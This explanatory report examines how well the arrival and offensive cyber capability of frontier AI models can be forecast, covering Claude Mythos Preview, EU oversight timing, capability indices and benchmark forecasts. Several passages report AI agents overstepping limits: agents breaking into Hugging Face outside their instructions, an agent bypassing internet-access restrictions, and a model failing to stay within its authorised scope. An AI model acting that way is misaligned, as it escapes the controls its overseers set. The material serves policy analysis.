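# Successive Frontier AI Models and the Forecasting of Dangerous Cyber Capabilities Before Release

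## The European Commission's warning and the three questions it raises

In early June 2026 Thomas Regnier, a spokesperson for the European Commission (the executive of the European Union), said that Claude Mythos was "not one off" and that "a new wave of powerful models" was coming to the market. Claude Mythos is a general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) model that answers questions and writes computer code. Its maker, the American company Anthropic, had judged it so skilled at breaking into software that it withheld the model from the public. *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, by Pisonero Hernández, reported Regnier's remark while European officials were still negotiating for access.

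The remark was a loose forecast. Researchers have tried to make such forecasts more exact by extrapolating from the computing power that developers use for new models, testing models on simulated attacks, and asking experts. How well these methods work matters to governments because a warning is useful only if it comes early enough to act on.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had told the European Parliament much the same on 19 May. According to Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives*, she expected more and more such models to reach the market from other parts of the world. She thought existing EU law provided the tools to deal with them, if Europe fully implemented it. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member, was less calm and gave Europe "a few months at most" to build its own systems. By 14 June, according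 to Reuters' *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*, Regnier was saying that Europe was already "seeing a new generation of highly capable AI models reach the market".

### What Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026

Both officials were reacting to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an announcement of 7 April. The company wrote that over a few weeks it had used an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find thousands of vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use to hijack a system, disrupt it or steal data from it. The flaws Anthropic reported were zero-days, meaning that the software's developers did not know about them and so had had zero days to fix them.

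The company gave three examples. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many other programs use to handle video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the problem.

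The last example, in the Linux kernel (the core of the software that runs most of the world's servers), shows why finding a flaw is only part of an attacker's work. The attacker also needs an exploit, which is code or a sequence of actions that uses the flaw to gain unauthorised access or control. Mythos Preview chained several Linux vulnerabilities together to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine, and Anthropic says it did so without human steering. Researchers' measures of offensive cyber capability cover both finding flaws and exploiting them.

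A patch fixes a vulnerability by changing the code to close the flaw. The maintainers of all three programs had issued patches by the day of the announcement. Many other flaws had no patch yet, so Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash of their details, a short digital fingerprint that does not reveal them but will let the company prove later what it knew. A patch protects only machines whose owners install it, and installation also takes time.

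Anthropic had no plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It gave access only to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It hoped to sell models of the same class eventually, once it had better safeguards to make a model refuse harmful requests or let its developer detect and block them. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) took the restriction at face value, as a way to give the whole software industry time to prepare.

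Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*, reported that some analysts saw such cautious releases as marketing. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, relayed a complaint from a friend in cybersecurity that outsiders could not evaluate the model and that Anthropic had not made clear under what conditions it found the flaws or what role humans had played. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus thought the danger was probably smaller than the company claimed, but he did not think this relieved governments of responsibility. If outsiders cannot tell whether a warning is justified or is just marketing, a public authority needs to be able to examine the model.

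### Why the Commission could not check the claim

In April 2026 the Commission was badly placed to examine Anthropic's model. The news site Semafor noted that the first group of organisations with access included none based in the EU. POLITICO spoke to officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe. Only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, had already run its own tests.

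RTÉ's *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says* reported that Regnier said on 17 April that the Commission was discussing Anthropic's models with the company. By 4 May, Commission staff had received a technical briefing on the model's cyber capabilities, according to *European Commission is in contact with Anthropic on Mythos, Dombrovskis says* (Brice and Strupczewski, 2026). The offer of access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, became public only in early June.

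Part of the difficulty was that the EU's AI Act places duties on companies that put general-purpose models on the European market, and Anthropic had not put Mythos Preview on the market. Laura Caroli, a researcher who helped draft the Act, told POLITICO that this was why the EU was sidelined. This is open to some dispute because, as The Decoder added, EU guidelines treat certain internal uses of a model as market release. Still, a law tied to market release is weakest in the months before a release, when a warning would be most useful.

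The timing also limited what the Commission could do. It enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office, which had a little over 140 staff in mid-2026, more than 40 of them in its safety unit, according to a parliamentary reply by Virkkunen that Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. In April the office could talk to developers but could not compel them to cooperate. Its powers to investigate, demand access to models and fine their makers began on 2 August 2026, almost four months after the announcement, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

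### Three questions inside one warning

Regnier's short statement contains more than one claim, and different evidence bears on each.

*Do stronger models arrive regularly?* Frontier models are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time, so a frontier model one year may be an ordinary model the next. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses the term in nearly the same way, but also counts models still under development. One reason to expect regular arrivals is that developers can increase training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Dean Ball, who helped to draft the Trump administration's AI plan, wrote in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that Mythos was "right about on trend" for its size and computing power. If so, anyone with similar hardware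 should be able to build a comparable model, and Regnier was right. He may have been wrong if Mythos owed its skill to something peculiar to one company. In the debate of 19 May, members of the European Parliament were already naming GPT-5.5, from the rival developer OpenAI, alongside Mythos, which is mild evidence for Ball's view. A real test needs release dates and compute figures over several years.

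*Can anyone forecast a model's offensive cyber capability before its release?* Even if stronger models arrive on a regular schedule, what they can do could still surprise everybody. Anthropic attributes the hacking skill of Mythos Preview to its general strength in coding and reasoning. If this is right, forecasts of general ability should carry over to cyberattacks. But the company also called the model a leap in these skills, and a smooth trend line would miss a leap. Ball observed that people had forecast expert-level hacking by AI for years. This is true but does not prove much, because it is easy to forecast that something will happen some day. A forecast is useful to a government if it gives a date, a level of skill and an honest estimate of the error, and if its author wrote it down beforehand. Ball's own judgement that Mythos was on trend came after the announcement.

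*Is the warning long enough for governments to act?* The Commission's action plan of 7 July 2026 made "early awareness" of advanced cyber capabilities a priority. How much warning is enough depends on how long the defence takes to prepare. Even an excellent forecast helps little if a ministry needs two years and gets two months, though a rough one may be enough if the defence takes a week to set up. Answering this question therefore requires evidence about governments and companies as well as about models.

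### Capability in a test, capability in a product, and harm

Much of the argument over Mythos arose because people were talking about different things. The thousands of flaws Anthropic reported are evidence of what a model can do in a test, where skilled staff choose the task, supply the tools and pay for the computing time. They are little evidence of how it would perform against an organisation that is watching its network. AISI, whose assessment supported the claim of a significant advance, said it could not be certain whether Mythos could successfully attack well-defended systems.

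Capability in a released product is what a customer can get the model to do. Safeguards and limits on access can reduce it well below the test result. In April 2026, Mythos Preview had no capability as a product for the general public, because the public had no access to it. Developers keep this control only while the model runs on their own computers. Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model, so users can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

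For harm to occur, somebody must also want to attack, find a target that has not installed the patch, get past any other defences, and do damage. A model may make each of these steps easier without any hospital or bank losing its systems. Harm may also come from models much weaker than those at the frontier.

AISLE, an AI security firm, provides an example of how easily people confuse these levels. Its researchers found that openly available models could detect several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had advertised, and Nolan reported this as a reason to think that the real risks were already out. But AISLE had given the models only the stretches of code that it already knew contained the bugs. Spencer Whitman of the security firm Gray Swan told Nolan that the hard part was finding weak points among millions of lines of code and then verifying that they led to a real exploit. AISLE's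 result therefore does not show that free models could match what Mythos Preview did, though it does show that a patient attacker might make some progress without Mythos by cutting a program into pieces and feeding them to a small model one at a time. Both findings come from tests rather than recorded attacks.

The levels do not always come in order. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of recent safety incidents. Virkkunen had warned that incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, were likely to recur. OpenAI's own agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke in while acting outside their instructions, so this kind of harm can occur before any criminal buys a product.

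### Notice, lead time and preparation time

Whether a warning comes early enough depends on three spans of time. Notice is the time between a government learning of a model's capability and the model's general release. Lead time is the time from a credible warning of a capability to when attackers in general can use it. Preparation time is the time a government or defender needs to put a given protective measure in place.

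The Commission learned of Mythos's capability by 7 April 2026, when everybody else did. In early June, according to ICT Business' *EU Pushes for Access to Anthropic’s Mythos*, Anthropic expected to release Mythos-class models to all customers within weeks. Reuters reported that on 12 June the company announced it would disable its most advanced models for all users, following an order from the US government, which suggests that general release had happened by then. On these dates, the Commission had about nine weeks' notice of this class of model before 12 June, and less than six weeks from the confirmation of its technical briefing. American officials had longer, because Anthropic had warned them at least a month before Nolan wrote on 10 April.

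Lead time was probably longer than notice, since a product with working safeguards does not yet give every criminal the capability. The head of one security firm told Nolan that people at Anthropic expected the capability to be broadly available in six to 18 months, which from April 2026 means between October 2026 and October 2027. This is a second-hand guess and deserves only modest weight, though it is compatible with Semafor's figure that open Chinese models are less than 12 months behind the frontier.

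The Commission's plan calls for a European capacity to evaluate AI models, including their cyber capabilities. The Commission announced this capacity on 7 July and expects it to be operational in 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That leaves between about six and almost 18 months to prepare. Because the plan itself took three months, the evaluators would start work roughly nine to 21 months after the April announcement. Attackers might have the capability six to 18 months after that announcement. These ranges overlap so much that nobody could have said in April whether the evaluators or the attackers would be ready first.

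Whether governments have enough warning must be judged separately for each measure, by comparing notice and lead time with the time the measure takes to prepare. *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* (Farrell, 2026) recounts that AISI published its test results within six days of Anthropic's announcement, and that two days later the British government sent business leaders an open letter with recommended precautions. Nine weeks is ample time to prepare a letter but far too short to build an evaluation centre.

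## Release dates, training compute and how regularly stronger models arrive

Whether Mythos was "not one off" depends partly on how often stronger models have appeared. Counting the models that beat every earlier one on a common measure is a better test of this than counting announcements, because developers release dozens of models a year and call most of them advances. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, maintains such a measure and records which model led it and for how long.

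### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from more than 50 benchmarks, which are standard tests with scored answers, into one number per model. Single benchmarks wear out. Once models solve nearly all of a test it has reached saturation, and it can no longer separate a good model from a better one. The index gets round this by giving each benchmark a difficulty and a slope and fitting an S-shaped curve to the results. In outline:

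expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the steepness of the curve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If a were 0.2 (an invented value), a model ten points above the difficulty should score 88% and a model ten points below it 12%. Epoch estimates all these quantities together, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks.

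The scale is arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. When Epoch launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of task a model could complete.

The index has some weaknesses. Developers can tune a model to well-known benchmarks, and Epoch sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more. A highly specialised model may score low even if it excels at its speciality. Epoch also refits the whole index as new results arrive, so old scores change slightly.

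### Eighteen records in thirty months

The table lists every model that took the top score between 29 February 2024 and 3 September 2026. The scores come from Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, except GPT-6 Astra's 167, which comes from Epoch's later page on that model.

| Date | Model | Developer | ECI | Days since previous record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 Feb 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 126.5 | 352 |
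| 9 Apr 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | 127.6 | 40 |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | OpenAI | 128.8 | 34 |
| 20 Jun 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 130.0 | 38 |
| 12 Sep 2024 | o1-mini | OpenAI | 136.6 | 84 |
| 17 Dec 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | 142.7 | 96 |
| 25 Mar 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 144.6 | 98 |
| 16 Apr 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 147.1 | 22 |
| 10 Jun 2025 | o3-pro | OpenAI | 147.5 | 55 |
| 7 Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.0 | 58 |
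| 7 Oct 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 150.3 | 61 |
| 18 Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 153.1 | 42 |
| 11 Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 155.1 | 23 |
| 5 Feb 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 156.2 | 56 |
| 5 Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 158.6 | 28 |
| 23 Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 161.7 | 49 |
| 9 Jun 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 162.5 | 47 |
| 3 Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 167 | 86 |

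Epoch's tables list two release dates for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25 March and 31 March. The earlier date matches the 98-day lead Epoch gives o1. Using the later date would make the longest gap 104 days and the shortest 16, but would not change the median.

Excluding the 352 days before Claude 3 Opus, the 17 gaps between records have a median of 49 days and a mean of 54. The list may be missing a record. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and a rival index from Artificial Analysis (2026) puts it level with GPT-6 Astra. If Fable 5.1 also held Epoch's record for two days, the last gap would split into gaps of 84 and 2 days, the median would fall to 48 days, and the gaps would range from 2 to 98 days.

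The gaps between records are fairly regular. If records arrived at random at a constant average rate, the standard deviation of the gaps would be about as large as their mean, and two or three of the 17 gaps would have exceeded 100 days. The actual standard deviation is about 24 days, and no gap exceeded 100 days. Since February 2024, anyone who predicted a new record within 14 weeks would have been right every time. Regnier's remark about a new wave was therefore likely to be right about timing, but it didn't specify what the new models would be able to do.

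However, the choice of starting date makes the result look better than it should. GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023, so there has already been a gap of nearly a year between records. Many records were also set by tiny margins. Claude Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8 points, while the 90% confidence interval on each score extends about three points either way. In an earlier edition of Epoch's data, Fable 5 scored slightly below GPT-5.5 Pro and so held no record.

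A stricter count includes a new record only if it beats the last counted one by at least three points. Starting again from Claude 3 Opus, this leaves nine steps, with a median gap of 96 days and a range of 49 to 174 days. A clearly stronger model has therefore arrived about every three months, though the longest gap was almost six months.

Epoch also fits a straight line to the records set by reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. From September 2024 to June 2026, the line rises 14 points a year. Extended to 3 September 2026, it gives 165.3, with a 90% band from 162.0 to 170.8. GPT-6 Astra scored 167, which is inside the band. This is modest support for the method, because the band covers more than seven months of progress at that rate.

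Such a forecast would have failed on the earlier trend, in which non-reasoning models gained about six points a year. Extending that trend to September 2026 gives roughly 145, a level that o3 had passed almost 17 months earlier, in April 2025. Epoch AI dates the speed-up to April 2024, some months before the first reasoning models were released, so even with hindsight it is hard to say exactly when the trend changed. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises an April 2026 report that found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability.

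### The models of autumn 2026

New models kept arriving after September. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reported the release of Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 soon after Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). OpenAI compared it with Fable 5.2 at launch, so Anthropic's model was already out. All three companies in the table of records therefore released a new flagship within the 75 days after GPT-6 Astra.

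Which of these models led depends on the test. On FrontierSWE v2, a coding benchmark, Fable 5.2 scored 69.9%, compared with 65.5% for GPT-6 Astra, 61.2% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 56.3% for Fable 5.2's predecessor. On AutomationBench, which tests business tasks, Gemini 4 Carbon scored higher than both rivals. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* put Fable 5.2 at the top of Artificial Analysis's index with 65 points. GPT-6 Astra had tied for first in September with 53 points, but the index's tests change from time to time, so the two scores may not be strictly comparable.

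OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims a 5.5-point lead over Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work. IBTimes UK noted that the leaderboard's score for Fable excluded nine of the 122 tasks because a fallback model had done them. The press reports give no Epoch score for any of these models, so the series of gaps cannot include them.

Chinese developers also released models steadily, though these were less capable than the leading US models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157.3 on Epoch AI's index in July. In August, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max scored 156.4 and a new version of DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 155.2. Baidu published the parameters of a low-cost model in the autumn. None of these models set a record. Epoch found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States and that Chinese models were seven months behind on average.

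### Training compute and the number of large models

The usual explanation for why stronger models kept arriving is growth in training compute. If this is right, a forecast of compute can also be used to forecast models. Epoch estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train frontier models had grown four- to fivefold a year.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, used this growth to forecast how many models would exceed fixed compute thresholds, including the 10^25 FLOP threshold that the EU's AI Act uses to single out models for extra duties.

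1. Project the compute available for all AI work. Training compute had grown 6.3-fold a year from 2017 to 2023, while another forecast expected total AI compute to grow 3.4-fold. Kumar and Manning gave the lower figure three times the weight of the higher one, which yields about 4.1-fold.
2. Assign part of it to training models for release: 40% in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to running models for customers and to experiments.
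3. Choose the size of the largest training run, which takes between 5% and 50% of the year's training compute.
4. Divide the rest among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. In those years models within a factor of ten of the largest took about 90% of the compute.

The table summarizes 1,000 runs of the simulation with varying inputs. It gives the median number of models released by the end of each year, with the 90% range.

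| Training compute above | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 FLOP | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

In the median forecast, almost one new model a week passes the lowest threshold by 2028. These would no longer all be frontier models, because the frontier rises too. The number of models released each year within a factor of ten of the largest stays roughly level, with medians of 14 to 16 and 90% ranges that run from 6 or 7 up to 35. A government that wants to examine the models near the top would have a new one every three or four weeks, and its workload need not grow.

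Kumar and Manning checked the method against 2020 to 2023, and every count fell inside the 90% range. This is a weak check because they had fitted the model to data from those same years. Epoch's count from April 2025 is a better check. Epoch counted about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP, six of them from the previous two months. If that rate had held, the total at the end of 2025 would have been about 55, above the median forecast of 45 but inside the range.

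The forecast is probably too low because Epoch's database includes only notable models, though this matters less for the largest ones, which are rarely missed. The projection of total compute matters more, and Kumar and Manning admit that they used their judgement to weight the two growth rates.

Training compute is also an imperfect guide to capability. Epoch estimates that xAI's Grok 4 used 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP and GPT-5 only 6.6 × 10^25, though it labels both estimates speculative. If they are even roughly right, Grok 4 used more than seven times as much compute as GPT-5, which came out four weeks later, yet scored about three points lower. Epoch's table has no compute estimates for the seven record-setting models that followed GPT-5. Frontier companies have largely stopped disclosing the figures that this kind of forecast needs.

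### What scaling laws predict, and what they leave open

The belief that more compute produces better models rests on scaling laws. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained many models of different sizes and measured how badly each predicted the next piece of a text. The average error fell smoothly as compute grew over many orders of magnitude. It was roughly proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so ten times the compute reduced the error by about 11%. If training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, a tenfold increase takes about a year and a half.

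This relationship is remarkably steady, but it predicts a model's average error over all kinds of text. The security concern is whether the model can write a working exploit, and that ability may change a lot or not at all when the average error falls slightly.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects examples of abilities that larger models had and smaller ones lacked, and that could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. It calls these abilities emergent. In one example, smaller versions of GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems, but the score rose sharply at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute. If hacking skill emerged in this way, a government could see harmless results for years and then get almost no warning of a dangerous model.

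In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) disagreed, arguing that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. If an arithmetic answer counts as right only when every digit is right, a model that gets steadily better at single digits will score near zero for a long time and then climb quickly. When they gave partial credit for the same answers, the curve became much smoother. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit.

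Most of this dispute was about models far weaker than those of 2026, but the arithmetic still applies to cyberattacks. Suppose an attack requires a model to complete 20 steps, and the model has the same chance of completing each one.

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

This is only a sketch, because real steps differ in difficulty and an attacker can retry, but it suggests that both sides were partly right. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a smooth trend may lie beneath a sudden jump, which helps forecasters who can measure the separate steps. It is less reassuring for a network's owner, who still experiences the jump because the damage occurs only when the whole attack succeeds.

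### Was Mythos a jump?

Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's hacking skill to general gains in coding and reasoning, which fits this picture and implies that rival models would soon follow. The company had predicted this in a draft of its announcement. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the draft, which leaked to Fortune before the release, called the model "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and said it "presages an upcoming wave of models".

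Gary Marcus argued that Mythos was close to the existing trend, and Dean Ball, who is more impressed by the technology, thought so too. Epoch's index mostly supports them. Epoch lists an early version of Mythos Preview but gives it no score, so the nearest substitute is Claude Fable 5, which shares an underlying model with Mythos, at least in version 5.2 of the two lines. When Fable 5 came out on 9 June, it was half a point above Epoch's trend line. If Mythos Preview was already as capable on 7 April, it was about three points above the line, or 11 weeks ahead of the trend, and still inside the 90% band. This probably overstates its lead, because Anthropic had two more months to improve Fable 5. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.7, only 16 days after Anthropic's announcement.

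A model could be on trend in Epoch's general index but well above trend in hacking, because few of the tests that Epoch averages are cyber benchmarks. Epoch maintains a separate Cyber ECI that draws on many cyber benchmarks absent from the general index.

Models with similar scores on a general capability index can perform very differently on a cyber test. In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) describes an attack on a simulated company network that AISI had built without a deliberate way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra, released eight weeks later, succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished, and OpenAI called it "a significant jump in cyber capabilities". Yet the two models are only about six points apart on both Epoch's index and Artificial Analysis's index. The test counts only completed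 attacks, so the result may reflect steady progress on the separate steps, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect. Even so, anyone who had looked only at the general index would have had no reason to expect such a large change in the test results.

Marcus was therefore probably right that Mythos's general ability was on the normal trend, but this is less reassuring than it sounds. If a model on that trend could find thousands of unknown flaws, the next models should be able to as well. Governments would have found a one-off result from a single laboratory easier to contain.

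### What could interrupt the stream

Training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026 provided a rough test of whether safety concerns slow releases. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in part of the company's reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces what succeeds. The company also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. GPT-6 Astra began to reach customers six days later. Anthropic disclosed on 31 August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer, and it released Fable 5.1 the next day.

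In September, after one of its agents bypassed a restriction on internet access, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. If it replaced the shelved model, customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer than planned.

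These pauses are hard to see in the release record. The 86-day gap before GPT-6 Astra was the longest since early 2025, and the pauses may have contributed to it, but three gaps of similar length occurred in 2024 and early 2025 without any such pause. The 75-day gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra was also not unusual. A longer pause, or one that several companies observed together, could have a much larger effect, but neither occurred in 2026.

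A single company acting alone has limited influence over when stronger models arrive, even OpenAI, which set 13 of the 18 records in the table. If all its models are removed from Epoch's data, the other developers still set 17 records between February 2024 and June 2026, the same number as with OpenAI included, and the longest gap between records is 96 days. The frontier would have been lower for most of that time, but Claude Fable 5 would have brought it to the same level by 9 June 2026. This comparison somewhat overstates what the other developers would have achieved without OpenAI, because they learned from its reasoning models and hurried to match them.

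Capabilities can also keep advancing during a pause in releases, as Anthropic's weeks of private work with Mythos Preview showed. When a company withholds a model, the release record shows a gap even though the capability already exists and someone might steal or misuse it.

Shortages of chips and electricity could slow the arrival of stronger models more than voluntary restraint. In the lower growth rate that Kumar and Manning used, the stock of chips grows 1.35-fold a year and their efficiency 1.65-fold, which together make about 2.25-fold. The remaining factor of 1.5 comes from AI developers taking a larger share of the world's suitable computing power each year. That share cannot exceed 100%, so this source of growth must end. The compute available for AI would then double about every ten months instead of every seven. The effect of electricity shortages is harder to calculate, but power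 stations and grid connections often take years to build, much longer than the seven weeks between records.

Even a shortage of compute would not stop models improving, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) describes an early example, a model a quarter the size of an earlier one that was trained with the same compute on about four times as much text. The smaller model did better on most tests.

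More recent cases are larger. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, used 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about a seventh of Epoch's speculative figure for GPT-5. It scored almost as high as GPT-5 had eight months earlier. Chinese developers may have tuned their models to the benchmarks, so the true gap between the two models could be wider. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was just under the 10^25 FLOP threshold, so even a perfect forecast using Kumar and Manning's method would not have counted it.

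The 2024 speed-up in AI progress coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning, and Epoch's April 2026 report attributes it to reasoning models. A government that tracked only chips and data centres would have missed this speed-up, the largest change of pace in the record. It would have done better to track capability directly, which for cyberattacks means using tests of hacking skill as well as a general index.

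## Statistical forecasts from benchmark scores and task length

Researchers have two main statistical methods for forecasting the hacking skill of AI models. They can predict a future model's score on a hacking benchmark from its release date, or they can measure the length of the tasks that models can complete and extend the trend. Neither method requires access to the model being forecast, which would have been useful to the Commission in April 2026. But, like any extrapolation from a trend, both can miss a sudden jump in capability.

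### Predicting a hacking score from a release date

Cybench is a widely used set of hacking puzzles from professional-level "capture the flag" competitions, in which players break into specially prepared systems and retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, February 2025) used a two-step method to forecast how well future models would do on Cybench and two other benchmarks.

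1. Fit a straight line to the general capability of the best models against their release dates. The measure of capability was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and pick the better one.
2. Fit an S-shaped curve that converts the rating into a Cybench score, using every model tested and not only the best.

In symbols:

rating = c × date + d

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(k × rating + f)))

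To make a forecast, put a future date into the line and the resulting rating into the curve.

Using a general rating as an intermediate step helps because few frontier models had Cybench scores but nearly all had an Elo rating. To test whether it also improves accuracy, Pimpale and colleagues took 38 older models and six other benchmarks, fitted each method to the earlier models and predicted the later models' scores. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) for frontier models, in percentage points.

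| Intermediate measure | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Common factor in benchmark scores | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date worked better than compute when the forecast used an intermediate measure. It is a proxy for both growing compute and better algorithms. The common factor, a single number much like Epoch's index, was slightly more accurate than Elo, but Pimpale and colleagues chose Elo because it was available for almost every frontier model.

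They also made separate forecasts for different levels of elicitation, meaning the tools, prompts and effort that testers use to get the best performance from a model. Elicitation can matter as much as the model. On a software benchmark, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with their simple set-up and 62% with the best public one.

The forecast Cybench score for January 2026 was 55% with a simple set-up and 66% with strong elicitation. The best guess for when the score would reach 90% with strong elicitation was December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029.

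Progress was faster than that. In *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports that most models scored below 25% through late 2024 and that the top score reached 82% in November 2025. Sean Peters (2025), in *extending cyber task horizons*, also gives a score of about 82% for Claude Opus 4.5 with one attempt at each puzzle, though Anthropic had used only a subset of the benchmark.

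The forecast for November 2025 was about 22 points too low, or seven to eight months late. Because the rating rises in a straight line, so does ln(score / (1 − score)). This quantity is 0.66 for a score of 66% and 2.20 for a score of 90%, so the forecast implies a rise of about 0.14 a month. On that path, models would have scored about 60% in November 2025 and reached 82% in July 2026. These figures are approximate because Pimpale and colleagues derived the two published points in slightly different ways.

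An error of 22 points is more than twice the typical error in the back-tests. Some of those tests covered forecasts only two months ahead, so they were a poor guide to the accuracy of a forecast nine months or more ahead. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that progress might be faster than they predicted, because almost all their data came from models that predated reasoning models. But their error range had a long tail of late dates, which would mean slower progress.

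The forecast was still useful. A minister who read it in February 2025 would have learned that AI would probably solve most competition-level hacking puzzles within a year, which was correct. But the forecast did not show what a score of 66% meant for a hospital's security. Peters argues that policymakers find task length easier to grasp, because anyone can understand what it means for a model to complete a six-minute hacking task half the time.

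### How METR measures a time horizon

The research non-profit METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled human needs for the task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) adds details.

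1. Collect tasks. METR's current suite has 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A program scores each result automatically.
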